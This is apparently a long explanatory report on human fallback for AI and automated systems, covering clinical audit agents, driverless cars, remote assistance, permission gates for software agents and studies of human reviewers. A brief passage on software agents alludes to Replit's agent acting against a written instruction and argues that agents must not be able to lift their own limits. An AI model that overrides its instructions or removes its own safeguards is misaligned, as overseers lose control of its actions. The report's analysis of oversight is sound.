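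The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, which was not true of Waymo's freeway closures. It limits the average number of errors, not their severity. Even the average sometimes exceeded the limit, ranging from 3.7% to 5.3% across eight hate speech detectors when the limit was 5%. The researchers used approximations to make the calculations manageable, so the proof doesn't fully cover what they ran.

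### Equal accuracy, unequal amounts of review

Chatrath and colleagues, most of whom work at the data company Scale AI, tested how much human review current AI agents would need. They gave 16 agents the same 750 clinical audits. In a typical audit, the agent has to determine whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the patient's records, applies the medical criteria and answers "yes", "no" or one of two kinds of "can't tell". It also reports its confidence as a percentage.

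The researchers used half of the audits to choose a confidence threshold for each agent, then tested the threshold on the other half. An agent passed if its decisions and the reviewers' together were right in at least 76% of cases. To allow for luck, the lower end of the statistical margin around the estimate had to reach 76%.

Without review, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had nearly the same accuracy, 72.8% and 72.5%. But to pass, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of the audits to a person, while Sonnet 5 had to send only 29.6%. A buyer who compared only accuracy would miss this difference.

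| Agent | Accuracy alone | Share reviewed | Estimated accuracy with review | Reviewer accuracy needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 83.9% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | Failed at any level |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

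Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better separated its correct audits from its wrong ones. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong audit, the correct one would have the higher confidence about 68% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure was 60% for GPT-5.4, and chance would give 50%. Across the 16 agents, this ability was almost unrelated to accuracy.

The designers' argument for fallback requires software that can find its doubtful cases, and these agents could do so only roughly. Even in the half of audits where it was most confident, Sonnet 5 was wrong about one time in six, and no other agent did better. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five confidence values, and no threshold between them was good enough, so it passed only by handing every audit to a person, which defeats the purpose.

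GLM-5.2 failed for a different reason. It handed over few cases and its estimated accuracy was just above the target, but its margin of error extended down to 72.5%. A threshold that looks good on the data used to choose it may therefore be unreliable. Chatrath and colleagues had already aimed 5 points above the target when they chose each threshold. Without that allowance, only 46% of the arrangements they tried at various targets would have passed, instead of 95%.

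The review shares rank the agents only roughly. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide, but Qwen needed 61.9% review and MiniMax 33.9% because Qwen had no usable threshold close to the target and had to overshoot. The available thresholds could also explain some of the gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, although Sonnet 5 ended up with both less review and higher estimated accuracy.

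No clinician reviewed the audits that the agents handed over. Chatrath and colleagues state that they assumed reviewers would get 90% of them right. They also calculated how accurate reviewers would have to be for each agent to pass (last column of the table). If reviewers were right 85% of the time, GPT-5.6-Luna would fail and Sonnet 5 would still pass easily. The calculation assumes that reviewers are equally accurate whichever cases they receive, but the cases an agent hands over are probably harder than average, so reviewers may do worse on them.

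The assumption also limits how accurate the results can be. If reviewers are right 90% of the time and the agents do worse than that even on their most confident cases, no combination of the two can exceed 90%. When the researchers raised the target from 76% to 85%, every agent had to hand over more than 90% of its cases. A hospital that wants 95% accuracy would first need better reviewers, or an agent that is more accurate than they are on the cases it keeps.

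Whether Sonnet 5 would be worth using also depends on the reviewers' accuracy, which is unmeasured. If reviewers are right 90% of the time, a hospital that has them do every audit makes 100 errors per 1,000 audits. With Sonnet 5, it makes about 144 errors but saves 704 reviews, or 16 for each extra error. At the costs used earlier, 5 for a review and 100 for an error, the hospital would save 3,520 and lose 4,400, so it should keep its staff on every case. But if reviewers are right only 80% of the time, they make 200 errors alone and about 174 with Sonnet 5, so the hospital would make fewer errors and still save 704 reviews.

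## Fallback when the system acts in real time

The AI agents in the clinical audits could leave a doubtful case in a queue because the patient's records would be the same an hour later. But a car keeps moving while someone connects and looks at the problem, which may have changed by then. Robots, aircraft and chemical plants have the same difficulty, so each of these systems needs something built in to keep it safe until the person responds.

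### A simple controller behind a capable one

Engineers worked on this long before there were driverless taxis. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, described a way to install new control software while the machinery keeps running, and applied it to equipment that makes semiconductors. The Simplex architecture has three parts:

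- the main controller does the work, and it can be so complicated that nobody can prove it safe;
- the backup controller performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to verify;
- the monitor switches to the backup while the backup can still recover.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They let the fast one rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, and a simple check tests whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

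A car's monitor can't copy this exactly, because it often can't tell whether a steering command is right. Sha's solution is to check something easier, which is whether the backup could still recover if the machine carried out the command. If it could, the command goes ahead, even if it is a poor one. His main real example is the Boeing 777. Sophisticated software written for that aircraft normally controls it, while the backup uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The main software should keep the plane within conditions the backup can handle.

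Having several advanced controllers vote can make a system less reliable. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's presentation of Sha's 2001 paper, illustrates this with a small model in which a program becomes less reliable as its complexity rises and more reliable as its developers put in more effort. Suppose a team could write one program with a 90% chance of working throughout a mission. If the team splits into three groups that each write their own version, each version has a 0.9³ ≈ 73% chance of working, and the chance that a majority works is only 82%. If the team instead divides its effort equally between the full program and a backup that is a tenth as complex, the full program's chance falls to 81%, but the backup's is about 98%, and the chance that at least one works is 99.6%.

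That last figure is based on the assumptions that the two programs fail independently and that the monitor always detects when the main one fails. Sha concedes that such assumptions are hard to meet in practice. The backup also does less than the main program, so "working" may only mean that it stops the car.

Sha treats people, too, as components whose behavior can't be verified. After major surgery, a patient may have a button she can press for more morphine, and the pump has to keep her safe even if she presses it when she shouldn't. A human fallback may need the same protection, because the person who takes over can also make a dangerous mistake.

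### When the monitor has to switch

The switch has to come early, since a car can't avoid a wall by braking just before it hits, as Foo points out. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed *v* = 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), and its backup controller can only brake, at *a* = 5 metres per second squared. To stop, it needs

*v*² ÷ 2*a* = 400 ÷ 10 = 40 metres.

If the brakes respond only *t* seconds after the monitor decides to switch, the car first travels *v* × *t* metres at full speed. The monitor must therefore switch before the gap falls to

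*v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*.

With a delay of half a second, the car needs 10 + 40 = 50 metres. If the main controller is accelerating when the monitor triggers the switch, and the car gains 1 metre per second during the delay, it needs about 54 metres. To be safe, the monitor has to allow for the worst that the main controller could do before the backup takes over.

The same formula shows how much room a person needs. Below, the remote worker's delay is roughly Cruise's, and the driver's delay is only an example.

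| Who brakes | Delay | Distance before braking | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup controller | 0.5 seconds | 10 metres | 50 metres |
| Remote worker who has to connect first | 5 seconds | 100 metres | 140 metres |
| Driver who has been reading | 7 seconds | 140 metres | 180 metres |

Uber's test car was travelling at about this speed in Tempe when its radar detected Elaine Herzberg 107 metres away. That was plenty of room for an automatic backup, but not for a remote worker or a driver who had to put down a book. (An operator who was already watching the road would have needed much less time.)

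These distances also depend on the brakes and the road. If a wet road halves the braking to 2.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 80 metres to stop. If the monitor still switched at 50 metres, the car would hit the obstacle at about 14 metres per second. To deal with such physical changes, *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a monitor that watches for uncertainty in how the machine behaves and can also trigger the switch. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) finds that existing methods for designing backup controllers, including those that back up AI, don't set a deadline for getting the machine back to safety.

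Engineers could always assume the worst road conditions, but then the backup would often take over and brake when it didn't need to. Uber added its one-second delay because it feared this kind of unnecessary braking.

A monitor also has to detect the obstacle. If it relies on the AI's perception of the road, it shares the AI's mistakes. Volvo's automatic emergency braking could have been a partly independent check on Uber's software if it had stayed on.

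### Who takes over in an automated car

The standard terms for driving automation come from the engineering organisation SAE International, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation wherever a human could drive). The three in the middle differ mainly in what the person has to do.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
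|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises constantly and intervenes when needed |
| 3 | Drives under defined conditions | Takes over after an alert or an evident malfunction |
| 4 | Drives under defined conditions | Doesn't have to drive to reduce the risk |

In an earlier edition, SAE International (2016) illustrated the difference between Levels 3 and 4 with two examples. In the first, a Level 3 car that drives itself in freeway traffic jams comes to a crash scene it can't handle. It signals the person in the driver's seat to take over, and she steers around the crash. In the second, a Level 4 car in a city centre develops a serious fault. It turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and calls for help.

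Some Level 3 cars can also pull over by themselves. The chair of the committee that maintains the levels explained in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that this doesn't make them Level 4, because they can't be relied on to reach safety alone in every case, for example if one fails on a bridge with no shoulder.

A Level 3 car alerts its driver with a takeover request, usually some combination of lights, sounds and vibration. She doesn't have to watch the road before the request comes, but she has to stay able to notice it and respond in time. She may get at least a few seconds to prepare, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE Updates Its Levels of Driving Automation*. The request therefore suits problems the car can foresee, such as the end of the stretch of road where it can drive itself, far better than sudden ones, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. From Level 3 upwards,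 SAE counts avoiding crashes as part of the system's job, although people sometimes assume that a Level 3 driver should catch hazards the system misses.

The SAE levels specify who is supposed to act, but don't measure how well they do it. A driver who neglects her duty to supervise still has that duty under SAE's definitions. A manufacturer can make the driver responsible for fallback by designing a Level 3 system, but that doesn't make her ready to take over when the request comes.

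### Finding a safe place to wait

A person who isn't already watching can usually help only if the machine can first reach a state where it can safely wait. For a car, this is called the minimal risk condition, such as being parked on the shoulder. An aircraft can't stop and wait in flight, so its backup has to keep flying it, and fuel still limits how long the crew can take to decide. A machine that can't safely wait at all has to handle the problem itself.

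The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the term "minimal risk condition" ambiguous. If a car stops in a freeway lane, the next truck may hit it. Pulling over is normally safer, but it was the worst choice for the Cruise car with a woman trapped underneath. The safe state depends on what has gone wrong, and the system may have to choose it based on an incorrect assessment of the situation.

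A stopped car can also endanger people outside it. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* describes a driverless car that became stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City, California, in August 2025. A highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get into it and move it. That December, a power cut in San Francisco reportedly stalled about 1,500 Waymo cars, disrupting traffic and public transport. Emergency workers who called companies for help reportedly waited up to 53 minutes. When that many cars stop for the same reason, they can block ambulances. These figures come from the senator's office, which published them while he was promoting a bill on autonomous vehicles.

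Since July 2026, California has required companies that operate self-driving cars to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, according to the California Legislature. The person who answers must know where the cars are and what they are doing. A car moving at 20 metres per second would travel 600 metres in 30 seconds, so the rule mainly helps with cars that have already stopped.

China has gone further in regulating how the car stops. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that from July 2027, Level 3 and 4 systems there must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human. The standard also specifies when a car must begin a manoeuvre to minimise risk and how to carry it out.

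### Remote help for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis still get help from people, usually through "remote assistance". A worker in an office gives the car information or advice, but the car keeps control of the steering, brakes and accelerator. In remote driving, the worker operates these controls. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Their replies are the most detailed public account of the practice so far, though the companies chose what to leave out.

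Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, compares its remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. A truck might send them a query about an unusual road closure, and it acts on their advice only if it finds a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, it is supposed to get to a safe state, for example by pulling off the freeway. In a typical request described in Motional's reply, the car stops safely, then sends a remote worker a description of the situation and a proposed plan. She can approve the plan or suggest another path, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pickup area. The car checks its surroundings again before it moves.

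As a last resort, Tesla's staff can remotely drive a car from a standstill at up to 10 mph to move it out of a bad position. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car from a freeway lane onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but as of February, it had never used it outside training. In both cases, the car has to stop or nearly stop before a person can move it.

Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The assistants answer requests from the cars rather than watching them, and a typical exchange takes only seconds, according to Waymo's reply to Markey. Waymo's cars drove about 4 million miles a week, or nearly 24,000 an hour. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 assistants working without a break could answer 8,400 an hour, or one for about every 3 miles driven. The staffing figures are therefore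 compatible with cars that ask for help every few miles or hardly ever.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars ask remote staff for help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites this refusal as a reason to doubt how autonomous the cars are. Waymo answered that the raw number isn't important, that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone replies, and that the rate per mile is falling. A raw count would indeed mix very different requests, some of which only concern whether a car is clean. But Waymo could show how much the service depends on people by publishing separate figures for requests that change the car's path and for cars that would have been stuck without an answer.

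The companies were more open about the delay in the connection. Markey's office found average one-way delays between 80 and 300 milliseconds, and cites research suggesting that 300 can make remote driving dangerous. Waymo's median was 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines, where about half of its assistants work. At 20 metres per second, a car moves only 2 metres further in the extra tenth of a second, though Markey's office treats the gap as a serious risk. The car travels much further in the seconds the assistant takes to read and answer the request. A slow connection matters much more for remote driving, where the worker has to react to live video.

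The companies also assured Markey that their cars would reject dangerous advice. A car can plausibly do this when it detects a cyclist in the suggested path. But cars often request help because they can't interpret a situation, and then they have little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information.

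Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that what matters is whether the car and the remote assistant are acceptably safe together. This is a better test than whether the assistant technically drives, since an assistant can cause a dangerous decision without touching the controls. Companies have begun to set voluntary standards for remote assistants' work. In 2025 an outside auditor checked Waymo's programme against an industry guide to remote assistance, and AVSC (2026), the consortium that produced that guide, has since published another on training and testing the staff.

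### Agents that have to ask first

Software agents can usually wait for a person more easily than cars can. If an agent needs approval to delete a database and the person who must give it is at lunch, the deletion can wait an hour. A company can therefore let an agent take reversible steps by itself and require approval for the rest. Suppose a task involves 200 actions, 4 of them irreversible, and each approval takes 30 seconds. Approving every action would take 100 minutes, while approving only the irreversible ones would take 2 minutes.

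The agent must not be able to remove its own limit. Sha requires the same of Simplex, where faults in the main controller must not corrupt the backup. Unlike Jason Lemkin's written instruction to Replit's agent, a permission system outside the AI model can refuse a command regardless of what the agent has concluded.

Runtime assurance refers to checks that restrict a system while it operates. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a version for high-risk agents, in which fixed rules allow an action, deny it or require a person to review it. If no qualified reviewer can answer by the deadline, the agent stays in a safe state or stops, and silence never counts as approval. For example, an agent preparing a medication order must first refresh an outdated medication list, then get a clinician's approval. If the list changes again before the order goes out, the approval lapses.

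Zabolotnii also argues against adding different risks together into one score. He describes a software company's example in which the system quarantines a message only if its combined score reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be a request for someone's password scores only 0.38 if nothing else about it looks suspicious, so it gets through. He prefers separate checks, any one of which can block an action.

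He compared the two approaches on 174 invented cases of coding agents proposing to change files. The combined score, using weights and a threshold from a published example, let through 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked and all 24 that needed review. This was partly due to a bad threshold, because the score did as well as the separate checks once he had tuned it with hindsight. On another 124 cases, which an AI model from a different company had written without seeing his checks, both methods let through 35 of the 79 faulty actions. Neither had a check for those faults, so no way of combining the warnings could have caught them.

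Pausing isn't always safe for software either. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave some in the old system and some in the new, so it should ask a person before it starts. An agent that defends a server against an attack can't wait for a person to respond. It needs a simple automatic response, such as disconnecting the server, and can then ask a person when to reconnect it.

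## Whether the human catches the AI's mistakes

Handing a decision to a person makes it safer only if that person notices the AI's mistakes. Some handover methods are designed for a reviewer who never makes mistakes, and European law treats human review as a main safeguard against bad automated decisions. In experiments, even specialists often miss an AI's mistakes. But staff in some real services have caught a fair number of them, so a lot seems to depend on the conditions they work in.

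### What European law requires of the human

Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. A bank that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the customer ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

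The rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes as processing without human intervention. A company might therefore hope to avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" on every refusal. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score.

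The 2016 wording of Article 22 is still the law. The European Commission has proposed rewriting it, but the member states' governments appear to have removed that change from a draft in early 2026, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that the governments have since agreed a negotiating position, but that talks can't begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own.

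The EU's AI Act contains more detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use for hiring. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the system's maker to enable the person overseeing it to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, override its output, stop it safely and remain aware of automation bias. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although police and border authorities can be exempt.

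None of this is binding yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that postponed them, cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

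When Article 14 does apply, it may do little to reduce automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on the makers of AI and neglects two possible causes of the bias, the design of the system and the setting in which people use it. For example, an employer could warn reviewers about automation bias but give them only 20 seconds per case, which may be too little time to catch the AI's mistakes.

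### The argument that people make poor safeguards

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in a 1983 paper about industrial plants and aircraft. A company automates a job because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the machine is doing it well. If the computer works faster than the operator or uses more information than the operator can take in, the operator can't follow its steps and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", in a passage quoted in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data.

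Bainbridge also pointed out that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people. The operator therefore has to handle the hardest situations after weeks of watching a machine do the tasks she used to practise on. A very reliable system may need the best-trained operators, because they almost never have to act.

Her argument is strongest for fast and complicated tasks. But checking an answer is sometimes much easier than producing it, and then a person can catch a computer's mistake despite being slower. For example, an official can compare a claimed debt with a payslip.

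The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a failure she had little power to prevent. The person shields the company and its technology from blame, as a car's crumple zone shields passengers in a crash. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little experience of flying by hand at that altitude had a few minutes to work out what was wrong. The Uber operator in Tempe fits the description only partly. Prosecutors charged her and not the company, but she could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road.

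*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies and proposals from around the world, 23 of them legislation. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, while others require officials to have discretion or "meaningful" involvement. Green argues that most research shows people can't reliably do any of the things these policies ask of them, so a rule that permits a bad algorithm as long as a human oversees it makes matters worse. It gives the agency a reason to adopt the algorithm and somebody to blame when it fails.

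Green wants a government agency to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable at all, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and to get public review and approval before using it. He doesn't want governments to ban algorithms or let them decide alone. His proposal sensibly puts the burden of proof on the agency. Most of the agencies concerned would have struggled to show that their oversight works, because hardly anyone tests whether their reviewers catch mistakes.

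### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Researchers have tested doctors by giving them wrong AI advice. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using the standard scale. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists thought was from an AI. The first 10 of these ratings were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
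|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the best group chose a wrong category, either the AI's or another, in more than half of the cases the AI got wrong. These figures somewhat overstate the danger to patients, because a radiologist who missed the exact category counted as wrong even though some neighbouring categories lead to the same treatment.

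Training doctors to use AI doesn't solve the problem. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 doctors who had each taken 20 hours of training in AI diagnosed six written cases with ChatGPT's advice, which they were free to ignore. Half of them received correct advice throughout, while the others received advice in which the researchers had planted errors on three of the six cases. The second group's diagnostic score was 14 percentage points lower. If the errors did no damage in the other three cases, the score in the affected ones must have fallen by about 28 points. The trial was small, but the training had covered how to evaluate AI output critically, so the result suggests that awareness isn't enough.

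Explanations can even make things worse, because they can make a mistake more persuasive without making it easier to detect. EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, some of them with recommendations from a model. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, easily understood explanation.

Doctors also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. In an American trial published in 2024, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The doctors with access scored 76%, and the others scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. So a human reviewer can add errors as well as remove them, and a hospital can't tell which its doctors are doing just by counting how often they override the AI.

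### Drivers who have to take over

A 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies found that drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to react to a request to take over from an automated car. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 54 metres in that time. Drivers were slower if they were holding a phone or tablet, and faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Most of the studies used simulators, where people know that something is likely to happen soon.

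The average takeover time is a poor guide for designers, who must also allow for slow drivers. In a 2017 experiment at the University of Southampton, 26 drivers could take back control whenever they felt ready. Half of them needed more than 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do, and more than 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. The slowest needed more than 20 seconds in both conditions. These drivers were under no time pressure, so they would presumably have been faster in an emergency, but a hurried driver may also steer or brake badly.

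A 2014 University of Leeds study found that drivers took around 40 seconds to get their steering fully steady after taking over from an automated car. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 800 metres in that time.

Designers can also overestimate how fast people react. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down by itself, and Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator. EDPS cites the two crashes that followed, in 2018 and 2019, as a counterexample to the idea that people and machines naturally make up for each other's weaknesses. The software wasn't AI, but the pilots were in the position Bainbridge had described. They had to diagnose a system they knew little about while it was pushing the nose down.

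### Skills that fade without practice

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skills after they start using AI comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland, which began using it in late 2021 to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A study published in 2025 compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

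If the doctors' skills really declined that much, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients at their original detection rate. The decline would also mean that using the AI had weakened the human fallback, because these doctors would take over if the AI broke down.

But the study can't establish that AI was the cause. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors were much busier. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over 2,000 procedures. Detection with AI in the second period was 25.3%, lower than the same centres' rate without it a few months earlier. Since AI normally raises detection, something else, such as the workload or the mix of patients, probably lowered the rate both with and without AI. The study is a good reason to keep measuring how well doctors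 perform without AI, but it is weak evidence of how fast their performance declines.

### Whether a person and an AI do better together

A team of a person and an AI often does worse than the better of the two would have done alone. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology combined 370 results from 106 experiments. They used a measure almost identical to the *d* described earlier, with positive values meaning that the team did better than its best member. The average was −0.23. The team did better than the person alone, by 0.64 on average.

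The result depended heavily on which of them was better to begin with. If the person was better than the AI, adding the AI helped (0.46), but if the AI was better, adding the person hurt (−0.54). Two of the experiments illustrate this:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who were good at identifying birds seem to have known when to listen to the AI. But when people who were little better than chance at spotting fake reviews checked the AI's answers, they couldn't tell a good correction from a bad one, so they changed some right answers to wrong ones. This is a problem for the usual plan of keeping a human in charge as AI improves, because human involvement lowered accuracy in the case where the AI had overtaken its reviewers.

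The meta-analysis is weaker evidence against fallback, however. In nearly all the experiments, the person saw the AI's advice and made every final decision. Only three divided the work between the AI and the person in advance. If a system hands over only the cases it is unsure about, the person can't introduce errors into the rest. The experiments also mostly measured accuracy, but a hospital might accept slightly more errors overall if its doctors caught the worst ones.

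### Call workers who overrode wrong scores

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see whether people catch an algorithm's mistakes in real work. When someone reports possible child neglect or abuse there, a call worker decides whether to investigate, with the help of a score that a model calculates from administrative records. Some time after introducing the tool, the county discovered that some of the model's inputs had been wrong, so workers had seen incorrect scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores workers saw with the ones they should have seen.

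The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. If the tool had underestimated the risk, they investigated more often than would be expected from the displayed score. They also investigated about 30% of the cases with the lowest scores. For the highest scores, an investigation was the default, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against one. But workers investigated only 66% of these cases, and they were more likely to reject the default if the correct score wouldn't have triggered it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found no clear pattern like this for other overestimated scores.

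This is better evidence than a laboratory experiment in one respect, because the workers were doing their ordinary jobs and didn't know that any scores were wrong. But many of the errors were mild. The researchers knew which scores were miscalculated but not which children were in danger, so some of the overrides may have been mistakes.

The workers could do this because they had information the model lacked. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves. When a score didn't match what the caller had described, they had a reason to look again. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment had only the same image the AI had supposedly read.

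### Breast screening in Sweden

Sweden's MASAI trial used AI to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 9 or lower, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

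The final results, published in January 2026, include interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. These cancers are the best available measure of what screening missed.

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
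| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

In the AI group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and women had slightly fewer interval cancers. The difference in cancers could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the trial met its target. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared.

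Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 65 would presumably have been found at a later screening or never have harmed the woman. The trial can't yet show how many women benefited from having a dangerous tumour found two years earlier and how many were harmed by treatment for a harmless one.

MASAI is still the strongest evidence that a service can reduce human work while remaining at least about as safe. It doesn't show how often radiologists corrected the AI, because its results are for radiologists and AI combined. A radiologist also read every scan, so it doesn't support letting software clear mammograms without a radiologist, as Vara's can now do.

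### Information, authority and motive

The Swedish radiologists and the Pennsylvania call workers had advantages that Uber's operator and the 737 MAX pilots lacked. They had minutes rather than seconds to decide, they stayed in practice by doing the underlying job every day, and they could form their own opinions.

An organisation can help a reviewer catch the AI's mistakes by asking for her own answer before showing her the AI's. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, researchers at Harvard found that methods of this kind reduced reliance on wrong advice, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Employers may also be reluctant to use these methods, since the AI saves little time if the reviewer has to work out every case herself.

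A reviewer who spots a mistake also has to be allowed to correct it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups to determine what help they could get. Advisers could change the group but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The EDPS reports that advisers had too much work and too little training, and that some managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. The low rate of changes is therefore not good evidence that the algorithm was almost always right.

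Giving a reviewer the authority to overrule an AI doesn't help if she doesn't want to use it. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to be fair, and others from one that wasn't. According to the EDPS, the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests above fairness. A reviewer can catch a mistake only if she thinks it is one. If a bank profits from unfairly refusing a loan, someone outside the bank may have to look for the mistake.

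### How rare the mistakes are

People are worse at finding things that are rarely there. In 2005, psychologists in Boston had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

To illustrate what happens as an AI improves, suppose a person reviews 1,000 decisions and misses errors as often as the volunteers missed tools, though nobody has shown that reviewers miss AI errors at the same rates.

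| AI's error rate | Errors caught | Errors left | Reviews for each error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 465 | 35 | 2 |
| 10% | 84 | 16 | 12 |
| 1% | 7 | 3 | 143 |

Reviewers get worse at catching mistakes as the AI improves, but the decisions still become safer overall because there are far fewer mistakes to miss. Each review becomes less valuable, though. At some point the organisation is paying for 143 reviews to catch one mistake, and its managers will be tempted to cut the time for each. Whether they should depends on how serious a missed mistake would be. Shorter reviews would be reasonable for parking fines but reckless for chemotherapy doses.

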